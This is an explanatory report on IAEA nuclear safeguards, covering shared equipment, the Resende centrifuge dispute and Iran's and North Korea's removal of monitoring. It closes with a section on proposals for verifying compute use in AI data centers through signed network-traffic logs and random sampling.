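After checking the device, the IAEA puts it under its own seal or a common seal. The operator may open it only when an IAEA inspector is present, and only IAEA staff may maintain the parts that matter for security. The agency must approve every software patch and upgrade, and generally installs them itself. A large change may require a new vulnerability assessment.

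When equipment cannot meet all these requirements, the IAEA may agree on extra measures case by case, or use the data only to check that other evidence is consistent. At Rokkasho, for example, the operator's own unauthenticated cameras can help inspectors read the serial numbers of fuel assemblies before the plant cuts them up. Shared cameras and radiation detectors provide stronger evidence that the fuel has passed.

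Tolk and Zendel write that the IAEA's general policy is to avoid sharing data, although almost every joint use arrangement involves some sharing. They count unencrypted data as shared once it leaves a tamper-indicating enclosure, even if nobody is known to have read it.

### Why the operator must declare first

Every instrument makes small errors, and an operator who sees the IAEA's readings before making a declaration can exploit those errors. If a plant produces 100 kilograms of material and the IAEA's instrument reads 99, the operator can declare 99 kilograms and remove 1 kilogram, and the declaration will match the IAEA's record exactly.

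| Operator's conduct | Declaration | IAEA reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100 kg | 99 kg | 1 kg |
| Sees the reading, then removes 1 kg | 99 kg | 99 kg | 0 |
| Removes 1 kg without knowing the reading, which happens to be 101 kg | 99 kg | 101 kg | 2 kg |

An operator who sees the IAEA's reading before submitting a declaration can falsify the declaration to match, and will then have a smaller discrepancy than an honest operator. The IAEA should therefore not release its data until it has received the declaration. An operator who has to declare first can still guess the reading, but risks making the discrepancy larger.

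Random errors give an operator a limited opportunity to divert material, because some readings will be too high and others too low. An operator who matched the low readings and declared the true amount for the others would leave a pattern, because the IAEA's total would gradually rise above the declared total. A constant error is more dangerous, because an operator who knows that the instrument always reads 1 percent low could take 1 kilogram from every 100-kilogram batch. For plutonium, that adds up to a significant quantity after eight batches.

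Delaying the operator's access to the data does not fully solve this problem. An operator could compare its own good measurements with the IAEA's old readings, find the constant error and use it in later declarations. This is a good reason to permanently withhold some data from the operator, which the IAEA's rules allow. The agency also needs independent samples and fresh calibrations to find such errors itself.

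The rule gives no protection where the IAEA only copies the operator's signal, because the operator already has the same reading. At Rokkasho, this applies to the 80 vessels with split signals, which the IAEA considers less important than the 12 with independent gauges. A copy of a data center's own usage records would have the same limitation. It could stop the operator from changing its account later, but it would not provide a second measurement.

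Having to declare first also puts pressure on honest operators. At Rokkasho, the IAEA checks material in the process about three times a month, so JNFL has to measure and report its stock quickly while liquid is still flowing through the plant. Tolk and colleagues advise that joint use may not be appropriate if an operator needs the shared data immediately to run its plant.

### Trust, repairs and cost

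Operators have understandable objections to these rules. They may have helped pay for an instrument in their own plant, yet they cannot open it or see its data when they want to. Many have never given the IAEA any reason to suspect them.

The IAEA still holds that such trust would usually let a partner alter the evidence. Only the agency's Director General can order an exception under the rules that Tolk and Zendel describe, so inspectors do not have to decide which operators deserve one.

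Repairs also cause practical disputes. If a shared instrument fails, the operator's technicians may be able to fix it within an hour but have to wait for the IAEA. The delay can interrupt the plant's work, and every agency visit takes plant staff away from their normal duties to act as escorts. If the technicians repaired the device without the agency, however, the IAEA would have to check all of it again. The IAEA also pays to maintain the parts it reserves for itself.

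The agency can reduce the delay without giving the operator access. Ehinger and Johnson recommend modular equipment with spare parts on site, and enough state-of-health data for technicians in Vienna to guide an inspector through a repair. If the operator allows a secure remote connection, the agency may be able to install patches without a visit.

Cost disputes often begin with decisions made before construction. The plant described earlier had to add several hundred meters of tamper-indicating conduit for its sensor cables. Tolk and colleagues write that installing the conduit during construction would have cost much less.

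At Rokkasho, JNFL had put sheaths around the air tubes in the tank where it first measures dissolved fuel accurately, to hold the tubes steady while the liquid was mixed. During commissioning, air collected under the sheaths and distorted the pressure readings. At the IAEA's request, JNFL cut the sheaths away at great cost. Everyone had missed the problem in the design, even though the Japanese had built an exact copy of the tank at a demonstration plant.

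The IAEA, the Japanese government and JNFL shared the cost of the safeguards project at Rokkasho, and other member states supplied equipment and development work. Ehinger and Johnson expect the operator to bear the largest share of the burden at such plants, which gives operators good reason to ask for a say in the design.

### Two inspectorates in Europe

The IAEA also shares equipment with the inspectorate of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which has had its own safeguards since the late 1950s, now run by the European Commission. Euratom inspectors cover all civil nuclear material in its member states, including nuclear-weapon states. Richter notes that the Commission has the legal power to deal directly with plant operators, while the IAEA has to work through governments.

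When Euratom's members without nuclear weapons joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they had to accept IAEA safeguards as well as Euratom's. They argued that Euratom was already an independent inspectorate, with powers over operators that national authorities lacked. They also said a second set of inspectors would duplicate its work, add to operators' costs and put more commercial secrets at risk. Critics outside Europe replied that Euratom's members would in effect be inspecting themselves, and that the IAEA could not give them special treatment and still expect other states to accept its full procedures.

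The parties signed an agreement in 1973 that came into force in 1977. Euratom kept its own system, and the IAEA gained the right to verify Euratom's findings, partly through its own measurements. At some plants inspectors from both bodies worked in joint teams, while at others the IAEA mainly observed Euratom's inspections. The agreement protected the IAEA's independence but left a lot of duplicated work.

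In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed on the New Partnership Approach to reduce duplicated inspection work. Under its principle of "one job, one person", an inspector from one body could carry out a task for both. They also agreed to share instruments, laboratories and training, although each still had to draw its own conclusions.

The public-key signatures in the IAEA's current cameras suit sharing equipment between the two inspectorates, and Gonçalves and colleagues report that the two have jointly operated a system for remote data transmission. This is easier than sharing with an operator because neither inspectorate runs the plants it checks.

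### The screened centrifuges at Resende

The Resende enrichment plant in Brazil uses centrifuges that the Brazilian Navy developed. In 2004, as Brazil prepared to start the plant, it put panels around the machines and refused to let IAEA inspectors look behind them.

Brazil said that it was protecting valuable technology, and comprehensive safeguards agreements do require the IAEA to protect commercial secrets. It also argued that inspectors could verify the uranium without seeing the centrifuges. An enrichment plant splits its feed into an enriched product and depleted waste, known as tails. The uranium-235 in the feed must equal the total in the other two streams, apart from small losses and any material still in the plant:

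*F* × *x*(feed) = *P* × *x*(product) + *W* × *x*(tails)

Here *F*, *P* and *W* are the amounts of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and each *x* is the fraction that is uranium-235. For example, 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium contains about 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. If a plant turns it into 100 kilograms of product at 4 percent, the product contains 4 kilograms of uranium-235 and the 900 kilograms of tails should contain about 3.1. Inspectors could tell from a shortfall that something was missing, regardless of the centrifuges' design.

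But the calculation covers only the uranium the inspectors know about. If one hidden pipe brought in undeclared feed and another took away the product, the declared streams could still balance. An operator might also rearrange the pipes between centrifuges to enrich uranium further than declared. The IAEA therefore wanted to see enough of the equipment to rule out such connections. Outside critics suspected that Brazil was hiding the foreign origin of its technology, and feared that Iran would demand the same treatment.

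The two sides settled the dispute in late 2004, after inspectors visited the plant that October. Brazil could keep hiding the centrifuges, but inspectors could now see the pipes, valves and connections around them. The plant opened officially in 2006. ABACC, the inspectorate that Brazil and Argentina created in 1991 to check each other's nuclear material, applies safeguards there alongside the IAEA.

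The compromise kept Brazil's main secret covered and gave the IAEA access to the places where uranium could enter or leave unseen. The arrangement works only if inspectors can confirm that no undeclared pipe runs behind the remaining panels.

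## Monitoring stopped by the host state in Iran and North Korea

Iran's dispute with the IAEA grew to include whether the agency could monitor at all, while Brazil's was about what inspectors could see at one plant. Iran accepted unusually close monitoring in 2015, began withholding the recordings in February 2021, and removed much of the equipment in June 2022. After military attacks in 2025 and 2026, it kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. None of these steps required Iran to defeat a seal or forge a signature.

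### The equipment under the 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work, and the others agreed to lift sanctions. The IAEA began verifying the limits in January 2016, with measures that included seals, cameras, sensors and daily inspections. CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) calls this the most intrusive monitoring scheme on the planet. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, said in 2017 that the agency had placed about 2,000 seals in Iran and that its cameras there took about half of the surveillance images it collected worldwide.

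The main new instrument was the online enrichment monitor at the Natanz enrichment plant. The deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 percent uranium-235. Previously, inspectors had to take gas samples and wait, sometimes for weeks, for laboratory results. The monitor measured the gas continuously as it flowed through a pipe.

Uranium-235 emits gamma rays with a characteristic energy, so a detector on the pipe can count them. The count also rises when there is more gas in the pipe, so the monitor needs pressure and temperature readings as well:

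*C* = *k* × *E* × *p*/*T* + *B*

Here *C* is the count rate, *E* the enrichment, *p* the pressure and *T* the absolute temperature. *B* is the background from uranium stuck to the pipe walls, and *k* is a constant from calibration. Solving for the enrichment gives

*E* = (*C* − *B*) × *T*/(*k* × *p*)

Suppose gas enriched to 3.5 percent gives 1,000 counts a minute above background. If the pressure doubles and the count rises to 2,000, the enrichment has not changed. If the count rises to 1,500 at the same pressure and temperature, the gas is at 5.25 percent and Iran has broken the limit. An operator who could make the pressure gauge read too high could hide this change, so the gauge needs as much protection as the detector. The monitor measures only the gas in its own pipe.

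The JCPOA covered items that ordinary comprehensive safeguards leave out. Those safeguards apply to nuclear material, which a new centrifuge does not contain. Under the deal, the IAEA monitored the machines that made rotor tubes (the spinning cylinders inside centrifuges) and bellows (the flexible joints between rotor sections). It tracked heavy water, which some reactors use to make plutonium from natural uranium, and uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for enrichment. With these records, the agency could have noticed if Iran was collecting parts and uranium for a secret plant.

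The Iran nuclear deal provided for electronic seals that reported their status to inspectors within each site, and for automatic collection of measurements at an IAEA workspace there. It did not require a data link to IAEA headquarters in Vienna, so Iran could later cut off the data by keeping inspectors from collecting it, without touching any instrument.

### Recordings in Iran's hands

The United States left the deal in May 2018. A year later, Iran began abandoning its own commitments step by step. In December 2020, days after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's parliament passed a law to end the additional monitoring unless other states eased sanctions. The law took effect on February 23, 2021, when Iran also stopped applying the additional protocol.

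Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, went to Tehran just before the deadline and agreed on a temporary arrangement of up to three months. Devices on a list the two sides kept confidential would keep recording. Iran would hold the data, and the IAEA could not look at them. Iran's atomic energy organization said it would hand over the recordings if the United States lifted sanctions and erase them otherwise.

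The two sides extended the arrangement by a month in May, and it then lapsed. For part of the summer, the agency did not know whether its equipment was still recording. On September 12, 2021, Iran agreed to let inspectors service the devices and replace the storage media. The full media would stay in Iran, sealed by both parties.

This was a reasonable stopgap. The agency could still authenticate the recordings and detect any deletions after Iran had stored them for months, and Iran kept something to bargain with. If diplomacy had succeeded quickly, the IAEA might have recovered an almost complete record.

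But the arrangement could not give timely warning, because nobody at the IAEA could see the pictures. A camera with a dirty lens or a broken lamp might record nothing useful for months before the agency found out. Iran could also still destroy the recordings.

### The missing recording at Karaj

The arrangement's weakness became clear at a workshop in Karaj, near Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. An attack damaged the building on June 23, 2021. Iran called the attack sabotage, blamed Israel, and then took down the workshop's four IAEA cameras.

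When Iran showed the cameras to inspectors in September, one was in pieces and another was severely damaged. The storage medium from the destroyed camera was missing. Iran refused to let the agency install replacements while Iranian security services and courts investigated whether the saboteurs had used the cameras.

Grossi called the suspicion absurd and said he doubted that a recording could simply disappear. No public evidence shows that an IAEA camera helped the attackers. Still, Iran's concern points to a real difficulty, because the enclosure that keeps the host from altering a camera also keeps it from checking what is inside. Iran was being asked to accept such a camera in a workshop that had just been attacked.

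On December 15, 2021, the two sides agreed that Iranian officials would examine a sample camera with IAEA inspectors present and that the agency would supply technical information. Iran would allow new cameras at Karaj before the end of the year but would still hold their recordings. The agreement let Iran inspect the design without opening a camera in use, but it did not recover the missing recording.

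By then the workshop had gone about six months without surveillance. In November 2021 the Wall Street Journal, citing diplomats, reported that the workshop had resumed work in August and had since produced parts for at least 170 advanced centrifuges. In January 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it was moving production to Isfahan, so the new cameras at Karaj soon had little to record. The agency installed other cameras in Isfahan.

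### The removal of June 2022

On June 8, 2022, the IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors voted 30 to 2 to criticize Iran over uranium traces that inspectors had found at sites Iran had never declared. Iran responded by removing the monitoring equipment installed under the 2015 nuclear deal, including 27 cameras and the online enrichment monitor. About 40 other cameras stayed because they were part of ordinary safeguards.

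The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the agency lost continuity of knowledge about the production and current stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, about heavy water, and about uranium ore concentrate. The IAEA says it will not be able to restore that continuity.

The IAEA kept track of Iran's enriched uranium in 2022 because inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants and measure the material. They could therefore report that the stock enriched up to 60 percent had grown from about 43 kilograms in May 2022 to more than 400 kilograms three years later.

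In May 2023 the agency put some cameras back in centrifuge workshops at Isfahan, but Iran again withheld the recordings.

| Period | Equipment from the 2015 deal | What a later handover of recordings could fill |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Recording, with data available to the IAEA | No gap |
| February 2021 to June 2022 | Mostly recording, with data held by Iran | Much of the period, but not the months without cameras at Karaj |
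| After June 2022 | Removed, apart from the cameras reinstalled in 2023, whose data Iran held | Only what the reinstalled cameras recorded |

### Why later access could not repair the gap

To know how many rotors Iran has, the IAEA needs an earlier count and a record of every rotor made or scrapped since then:

present stock = earlier stock + production − scrapped rotors

Suppose inspectors counted 1,000 rotors before monitoring stopped. When they return, Iran shows them 1,400 and declares that it made 400 and scrapped none. The count matches the declaration, but it would also match if Iran had made 600 and hidden 200. Without a production record, the inspectors' count is only a lower limit on the number of rotors Iran has.

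The agency might narrow the range of production estimates by interviewing workers, checking purchases of carbon fiber and comparing wear on the manufacturing equipment with the declared output. However, Iran would control much of that evidence, and reasonable estimates could still differ by enough centrifuges to equip a small plant. The IAEA warned in September 2022 that establishing a new baseline would take considerable time and would leave some uncertainty.

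A full handover of the old recordings would help only with the months they cover. The agency would still have to connect a count from 2021 to one made years later, with unrecorded production in between.

A secret enrichment plant needs both centrifuges and uranium to feed them, and the IAEA can no longer be sure it knows about all of Iran's centrifuges or all of its uranium. This doesn't show that Iran built such a plant.

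### The attacks of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. The IAEA arranged to inspect the plant on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning and the agency canceled the visit. The United States struck three sites on June 22, and the attacks ended two days later.

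Inspectors had visited the underground plant at Fordow on June 10 and the pilot plant at Natanz on June 11. The agency used those visits, Iran's declarations and the plants' past operation to estimate that Iran held 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on June 13. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. At 60 percent, that stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

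Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi on June 13 that Iran would take special measures to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran would have to declare any transfer of material out of a safeguarded facility. The agency has not been able to establish whether Iran moved any. The uranium enriched to 60 percent could fit in 16 or more cylinders, each about a meter long and 12 centimeters across (Rauf 2025, *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*).

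By the end of June the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons. On July 2 President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA later concluded that it had also lost continuity of knowledge about the uranium at the affected sites.

The IAEA calls the loss of the centrifuge record irreversible, but it does not say that about this loss, which it wants to address urgently. Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the agency, notes that the IAEA still has records from just before the attacks, including a count of the tagged storage cylinders. Inspectors could look for those cylinders, measure their contents and compare the results with the old inventory.

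The bombing has made even that uncertain. Rauf lists unexploded weapons, toxic chemicals and radioactive contamination among the hazards, and he thinks Iran itself may struggle to account for material that the strikes scattered. Inspectors might not be able to tell whether missing cylinders are under rubble or someone took them away. Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed before the attacks, and it could likewise attribute almost any shortfall to the bombs.

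### Which sites inspectors reached after June 2025

Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) says that the IAEA has inspected only Bushehr, Iran's nuclear power plant, "since last June". If that means June 2025, the agency's documents contradict it.

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one minor location where it uses nuclear material. The IAEA counts 13 of the facilities as unaffected by the 2025 attacks, including three at Bushehr. The attacks affected eight others, and Iran says they also affected the new Isfahan plant.

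| Dates | Sites the IAEA inspected |
|---|---|
| August 27–28, 2025 | Bushehr |
| September to early November 2025 | Bushehr and four facilities in Tehran |
| Mid-November 2025 to late January 2026 | Four more unaffected facilities, at Isfahan |
| February 14–15, 2026 | The minor location in Tehran and a waste store at Karaj |
| June 1–3, 2026 | Bushehr |
| September 12–15, 2026 | Bushehr |

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) lists the visits of that autumn. According to its February 2026 report of the same title, inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 unaffected facilities at least once by February 27, all except Karun, a power plant in an early stage of construction that contains no nuclear material. They had visited none of the affected facilities.

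On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and verification stopped. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) records only the June visit to Bushehr after the attack. Associated Press correctly reported in June that Bushehr was the only facility inspected since the February report. The later wording probably came from that statement.

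Inspectors had no access to any facility between the June and September reports, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. The inspectors returned to Bushehr a few days later.

The visits were useful but covered places of less concern, such as Bushehr, which runs on Russian uranium enriched to about 4.5 percent. Since the 2025 attacks, inspectors have not entered the sites where the uranium enriched to 60 percent was last known to be.

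### Iran's reasons and the agency's replies

Iran mainly argues that it cannot carry out normal safeguards under attack. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made this "legally untenable and materially impracticable". According to Rauf, Iran has also argued that its safeguards agreement contains no provisions for war.

The IAEA accepts that the situation is unprecedented. It has offered to adapt its procedures to Iran's security concerns, but holds that the agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it. Grossi wrote on February 3 that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the end of perceived threats.

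A compromise seemed possible for a few months in 2025. On September 9, Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Iran would report on the bombed facilities and their material, and the IAEA would keep giving advance notice of visits to the undamaged ones. Iran allowed some of those visits but did not deliver the report. On November 20, the Board adopted another resolution against Iran, and Iran declared the agreement terminated the same day.

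Iran also says access to the bombed sites is physically impossible, which may be true of some buildings. But satellite images from early 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, so at least the entrance was reachable. The images could not show what the vehicles were doing or whether the tunnels were safe.

The agency suggested that inspectors first examine the design documents for the new Isfahan plant at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organization in Tehran. This would keep the inspectors out of danger, but it wouldn't address Iran's worry about revealing the plant's location to a future attacker.

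Confidentiality has become a larger part of the dispute. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported, Iran complained to the agency about a US offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program and said that nobody must disclose or misuse what inspectors learn. An accurate account of where the surviving uranium is would help anyone planning another strike, so Iran has an understandable reason to withhold it. The IAEA needs the same account to show that Iran has not diverted the material. Encryption can protect the account on its way to Vienna, but it cannot reassure a state that fears a leak from the agency itself.

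Sanctions are the third and oldest reason. Iran linked the 2021 recordings to sanctions relief. Its reported conditions for full cooperation in 2025 included guarantees against further attacks, continued enrichment and no return of United Nations sanctions. Those sanctions returned on September 28, 2025, after European parties to the 2015 deal used its "snapback" mechanism. Iran regards the step as void. The IAEA answers that Iran's safeguards duties come from its agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not depend on the 2015 deal.

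The war helps explain why Iran refuses access to the bombed sites, which it had let inspectors enter until days before the first strike. But it cannot explain the camera removals of 2022 or the agency's unanswered questions about undeclared sites, which go back to 2019.

### From the Board to the Security Council

The Board's June 2025 finding was based on Iran's failure to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared locations, not on the missing cameras. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three of these locations, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi said Iran had repeatedly failed to give credible answers and had tried to sanitize the locations.

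The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board put this off at five meetings in the hope that Iran would cooperate. A Board resolution of June 10, 2026, passed by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, again asked Iran for complete information on its nuclear material and the access needed to check it. Two weeks later, Euronews' *IAEA chief says nuclear inspections of Iran's enrichment sites 'going to happen'* (2026) reported that Grossi was relying on a memorandum that the United States and Iran had signed, but the inspections did not happen.

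On September 9, 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any action. The last such report, in 2006, led to several rounds of sanctions.

Iran rejected the decision. Its foreign ministry said the alleged non-compliance resulted from the attacks on its facilities, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Associated Press (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA called the resolution a political tool and suggested that inspections were impossible during the war. That week the United States had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers, and Iran had struck American targets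 in Jordan.

The referral had not restored access by November. In a report dated November 13, the IAEA said it was increasingly concerned about the Isfahan plant it had planned to visit 17 months earlier. It still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the agency that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while the US president was threatening further attacks. The IAEA proposed gradual steps and said it could send inspectors at short notice.

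Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

### North Korea's removals in 2002 and 2009

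North Korea had already shown how quickly a host state can end monitoring. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium program at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The IAEA monitored the freeze with seals, cameras and inspectors who stayed on site. The sealed material included about 8,000 spent fuel rods containing an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, more than three significant quantities.

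The agreement broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium and its partners stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its equipment. When the agency did not comply, North Korea broke the seals and disabled the cameras. The inspectors left on December 31, and ten days later North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

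The IAEA knew within days what North Korea had done, and the Board reported it to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council imposed no sanctions at the time. Later that year, North Korea said it had reprocessed the fuel rods, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear device. The Council imposed sanctions within a week of the test.

Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in July 2007 under a new agreement. In April 2009 the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, and North Korea ordered the inspectors out the next day. This time they removed the seals and switched off the cameras themselves before leaving. North Korea carried out its second nuclear test on May 25.

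| | North Korea, 2002 | North Korea, 2009 | Iran, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment lost | Seals and cameras on the frozen plutonium program | All seals and cameras at Yongbyon | 27 cameras and other devices from the 2015 deal |
| Inspectors | Left within about ten days | Left within days | Kept visiting declared nuclear material until June 2025 |
| Next known step | Reprocessing of the fuel rods | Nuclear test within six weeks | Growing stock of 60 percent uranium |
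| Security Council | Report in 2003, sanctions only after the 2006 test | Sanctions after the test | No referral over the removal |

North Korea cut off monitoring more completely than Iran, which allowed ordinary safeguards to continue for three years and used partial access as a bargaining tool. Iran has also remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the agency can still insist on its legal right to return.

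The IAEA now studies North Korea mostly from a distance. In June 2025 Grossi told the Board about signs that the country was again reprocessing fuel, including the almost continuous operation of a steam plant that serves the laboratory. Such signs can show that a building is in use but not how much plutonium comes out of it.

### Detection and enforcement

In each case the agency quickly learned that the monitoring had stopped. It knew which equipment it had lost and which earlier records it could still trust, and at Karaj it could identify the camera whose recording was missing. When links failed in Ukraine, by contrast, the agency did not at first know why the data had stopped. The equipment prevented Iran and North Korea from ending the monitoring secretly, so they had to accept the suspicion that followed.

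But the warning gave little indication of what would come next. A state may remove cameras to gain leverage in a negotiation or because it plans to build a bomb, and the removal alone does not show which. In North Korea, the suspicion of a weapons program proved correct. In Iran, the missing record leaves open whether there are hidden centrifuges.

No device could force either state to let inspectors back in. When monitoring is interrupted, the agency's staff have to report it, the Board has to agree on a response, and the Security Council has to act without a veto. Any of them may hesitate. A former IAEA official and a former US diplomat told CNN that the agency had sometimes played down problems in Iran for political reasons, partly to avoid confrontation.

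The warning is also less useful if the state needs little time for its next step. The US negotiators of the 2015 deal wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon. By June 2022, when Iran removed the cameras, outside estimates of that time had fallen to a few weeks. The same equipment would have given governments much more useful warning in 2016.

Diplomatic pressure risked provoking the host state into restricting monitoring further. Iran removed the cameras after a Board resolution in 2022 and ended the Cairo agreement after another in 2025. North Korea expelled inspectors after a statement by the Security Council. Both countries might have acted anyway, but other governments that wanted to protect the remaining access had a reason to avoid criticizing the host.

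Military force did not restore the monitoring either. Inspectors could still measure Iran's highly enriched uranium in the days before the June 2025 attacks but have not seen it since.

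## Proposals for attested logging in AI data centers

Iran and North Korea stopped their monitoring openly. Most proposals for AI agreements concentrate on a different danger, a state that stays in the agreement and cheats in secret. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, states the goal as deterrence. Cheating does not pay if

*q* × *C* > *G*

where *q* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain. Monitoring equipment can raise only *q*. The cost *C* depends on how other states respond.

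The proposals differ mainly in whether they put the recording device on the data center's network cables, inside the AI chips, or in the room and at the entrance. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists facts that states could verify today or soon. They include how much computing power a developer has, roughly where it is, and how much of it goes to training (building a model from data) or inference (running the finished model to answer requests). Among other methods, it suggests an audit trail that is hard to falsify.

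### Recording what passes through the cables

Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, and wrote his design for rivals such as the United States and China. He calls the inspected side the prover and the inspecting side the verifier. In the worst case, the prover is an operator working with its host state and all of that state's other companies, much like the adversary the IAEA assumes. The verifier is also a state working with its companies, and it may want to steal the operator's models. In a US-Chinese agreement, each country would be the prover at home and the verifier abroad.

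The recording device is a network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable. It sits where data enters and leaves a group of AI servers. For inference, the group could be a few hundred chips. For training, it might have to be a whole cluster, because the chips exchange far more data with one another.

The tap divides the traffic into slices and computes a hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the data changes, but does not reveal the data. The tap signs the hashes and sends them to the verifier. Nobody can reprogram the tap, and it does not interpret the traffic, so an attacker has little to exploit.

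| Record | Who keeps it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signed fingerprints of all traffic | Verifier and operator | Fix what passed through the cable without revealing it |
| The traffic itself | Operator | Later checks of selected slices |
| Manifest, a list of what each stretch of traffic contains | Operator, with an optional summary for the verifier | The operator's declaration |
| Model, software versions and other settings | Operator | Rerunning the computation |

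The signed fingerprints are the attested log. An operator can write a false manifest but cannot later substitute different traffic data, because the new data would not match the signed fingerprints.

Unlike the IAEA's cameras, the tap does not timestamp its records, because a dishonest verifier could build a tap that hides stolen information in the last digits of each time stamp. Instead, the operator and the verifier each record when a fingerprint arrives. The outgoing cable also passes through an optical splitter, essentially two glass fibers fused together, which gives the operator an identical copy of everything the tap sends. The operator computes the same fingerprints and would notice anything extra in the message.

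### Checking selected work inside the building

The fingerprints show that the operator has not changed its records, but not whether the recorded work was allowed. Cankaya would check a random sample in a sealed-off computer room inside the operator's own building:

1. The verifier picks fingerprints at random and sends the list in over a one-way link.
2. The operator delivers the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the settings to the room.
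3. Three small computer systems receive the data. The operator trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each recomputes the fingerprints, and if any data are missing or do not match, the operator has failed the check.
4. Each system reruns the declared computation to see whether it gives the recorded output. It then looks for violations, such as the use of an unapproved model.
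5. If the systems agree, the verdict leaves over a link that both sides can read. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

The operator's models and its users' requests therefore never leave the building, even in encrypted form. If the sample is clean, the verdict can be just the list of fingerprints checked. A dishonest verifier could still leak information one bit at a time by making its system fail on purpose, so the two sides would agree on a maximum number of faults. The room needs stricter protection than the rest of the data center because the verifier's programmable computers handle the operator's secrets there. It could be as small as three server racks, which would make it easier to guard.

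This part of the design follows research on inspecting nuclear warheads, a different field from IAEA safeguards. In a system called CIVET, a computer analyzed radiation readings from a warhead and showed inspectors only whether the warhead had passed.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable because the number of checks needed to detect a given rate of violations does not depend on the size of the data center. If a share *p* of all requests breaks the rules, the chance that *n* random checks miss every violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 clean checks, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that violations make up less than 1 percent of requests, and after 10,000 that they make up less than 0.03 percent.

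In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.03 percent is still about 5 million requests. Sampling could therefore rule out large-scale cheating but not a small number of dangerous requests. The calculation also assumes that the log is complete and that no check misses a violation.

Cankaya's fallback, zero-knowledge proofs, would remove the need for the computer room. With these, the operator proves mathematically that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. One existing method takes about 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one run of a medium-sized language model. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough for the 0.03 percent limit. But these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, and nobody has yet found an efficient way to make them reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips.

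### Why guards come before seals

A tap can sign every record correctly and still miss forbidden work if someone runs a second cable around it. Cankaya therefore treats physical security as a precondition. The two sides would continuously monitor who enters the data center, which devices those people touch, how the taps are wired, and whether the servers give off suspicious radio signals or sounds. They would also inspect seals, sensors and optical parts at random.

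Seals, tamper-indicating enclosures and hardware keys add protection, but the design never relies on them alone. Cankaya doubts that anyone can soon guarantee that an unguarded device would reveal tampering by a highly capable state. Chips are especially hard to check. Researchers have planted a hidden flaw in a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits. According to Cankaya, arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival nuclear powers could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

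Each side would therefore trust only its own chips. The parts that both must trust are optical, such as the splitters, and either side can examine them under a microscope or take them to a laboratory.

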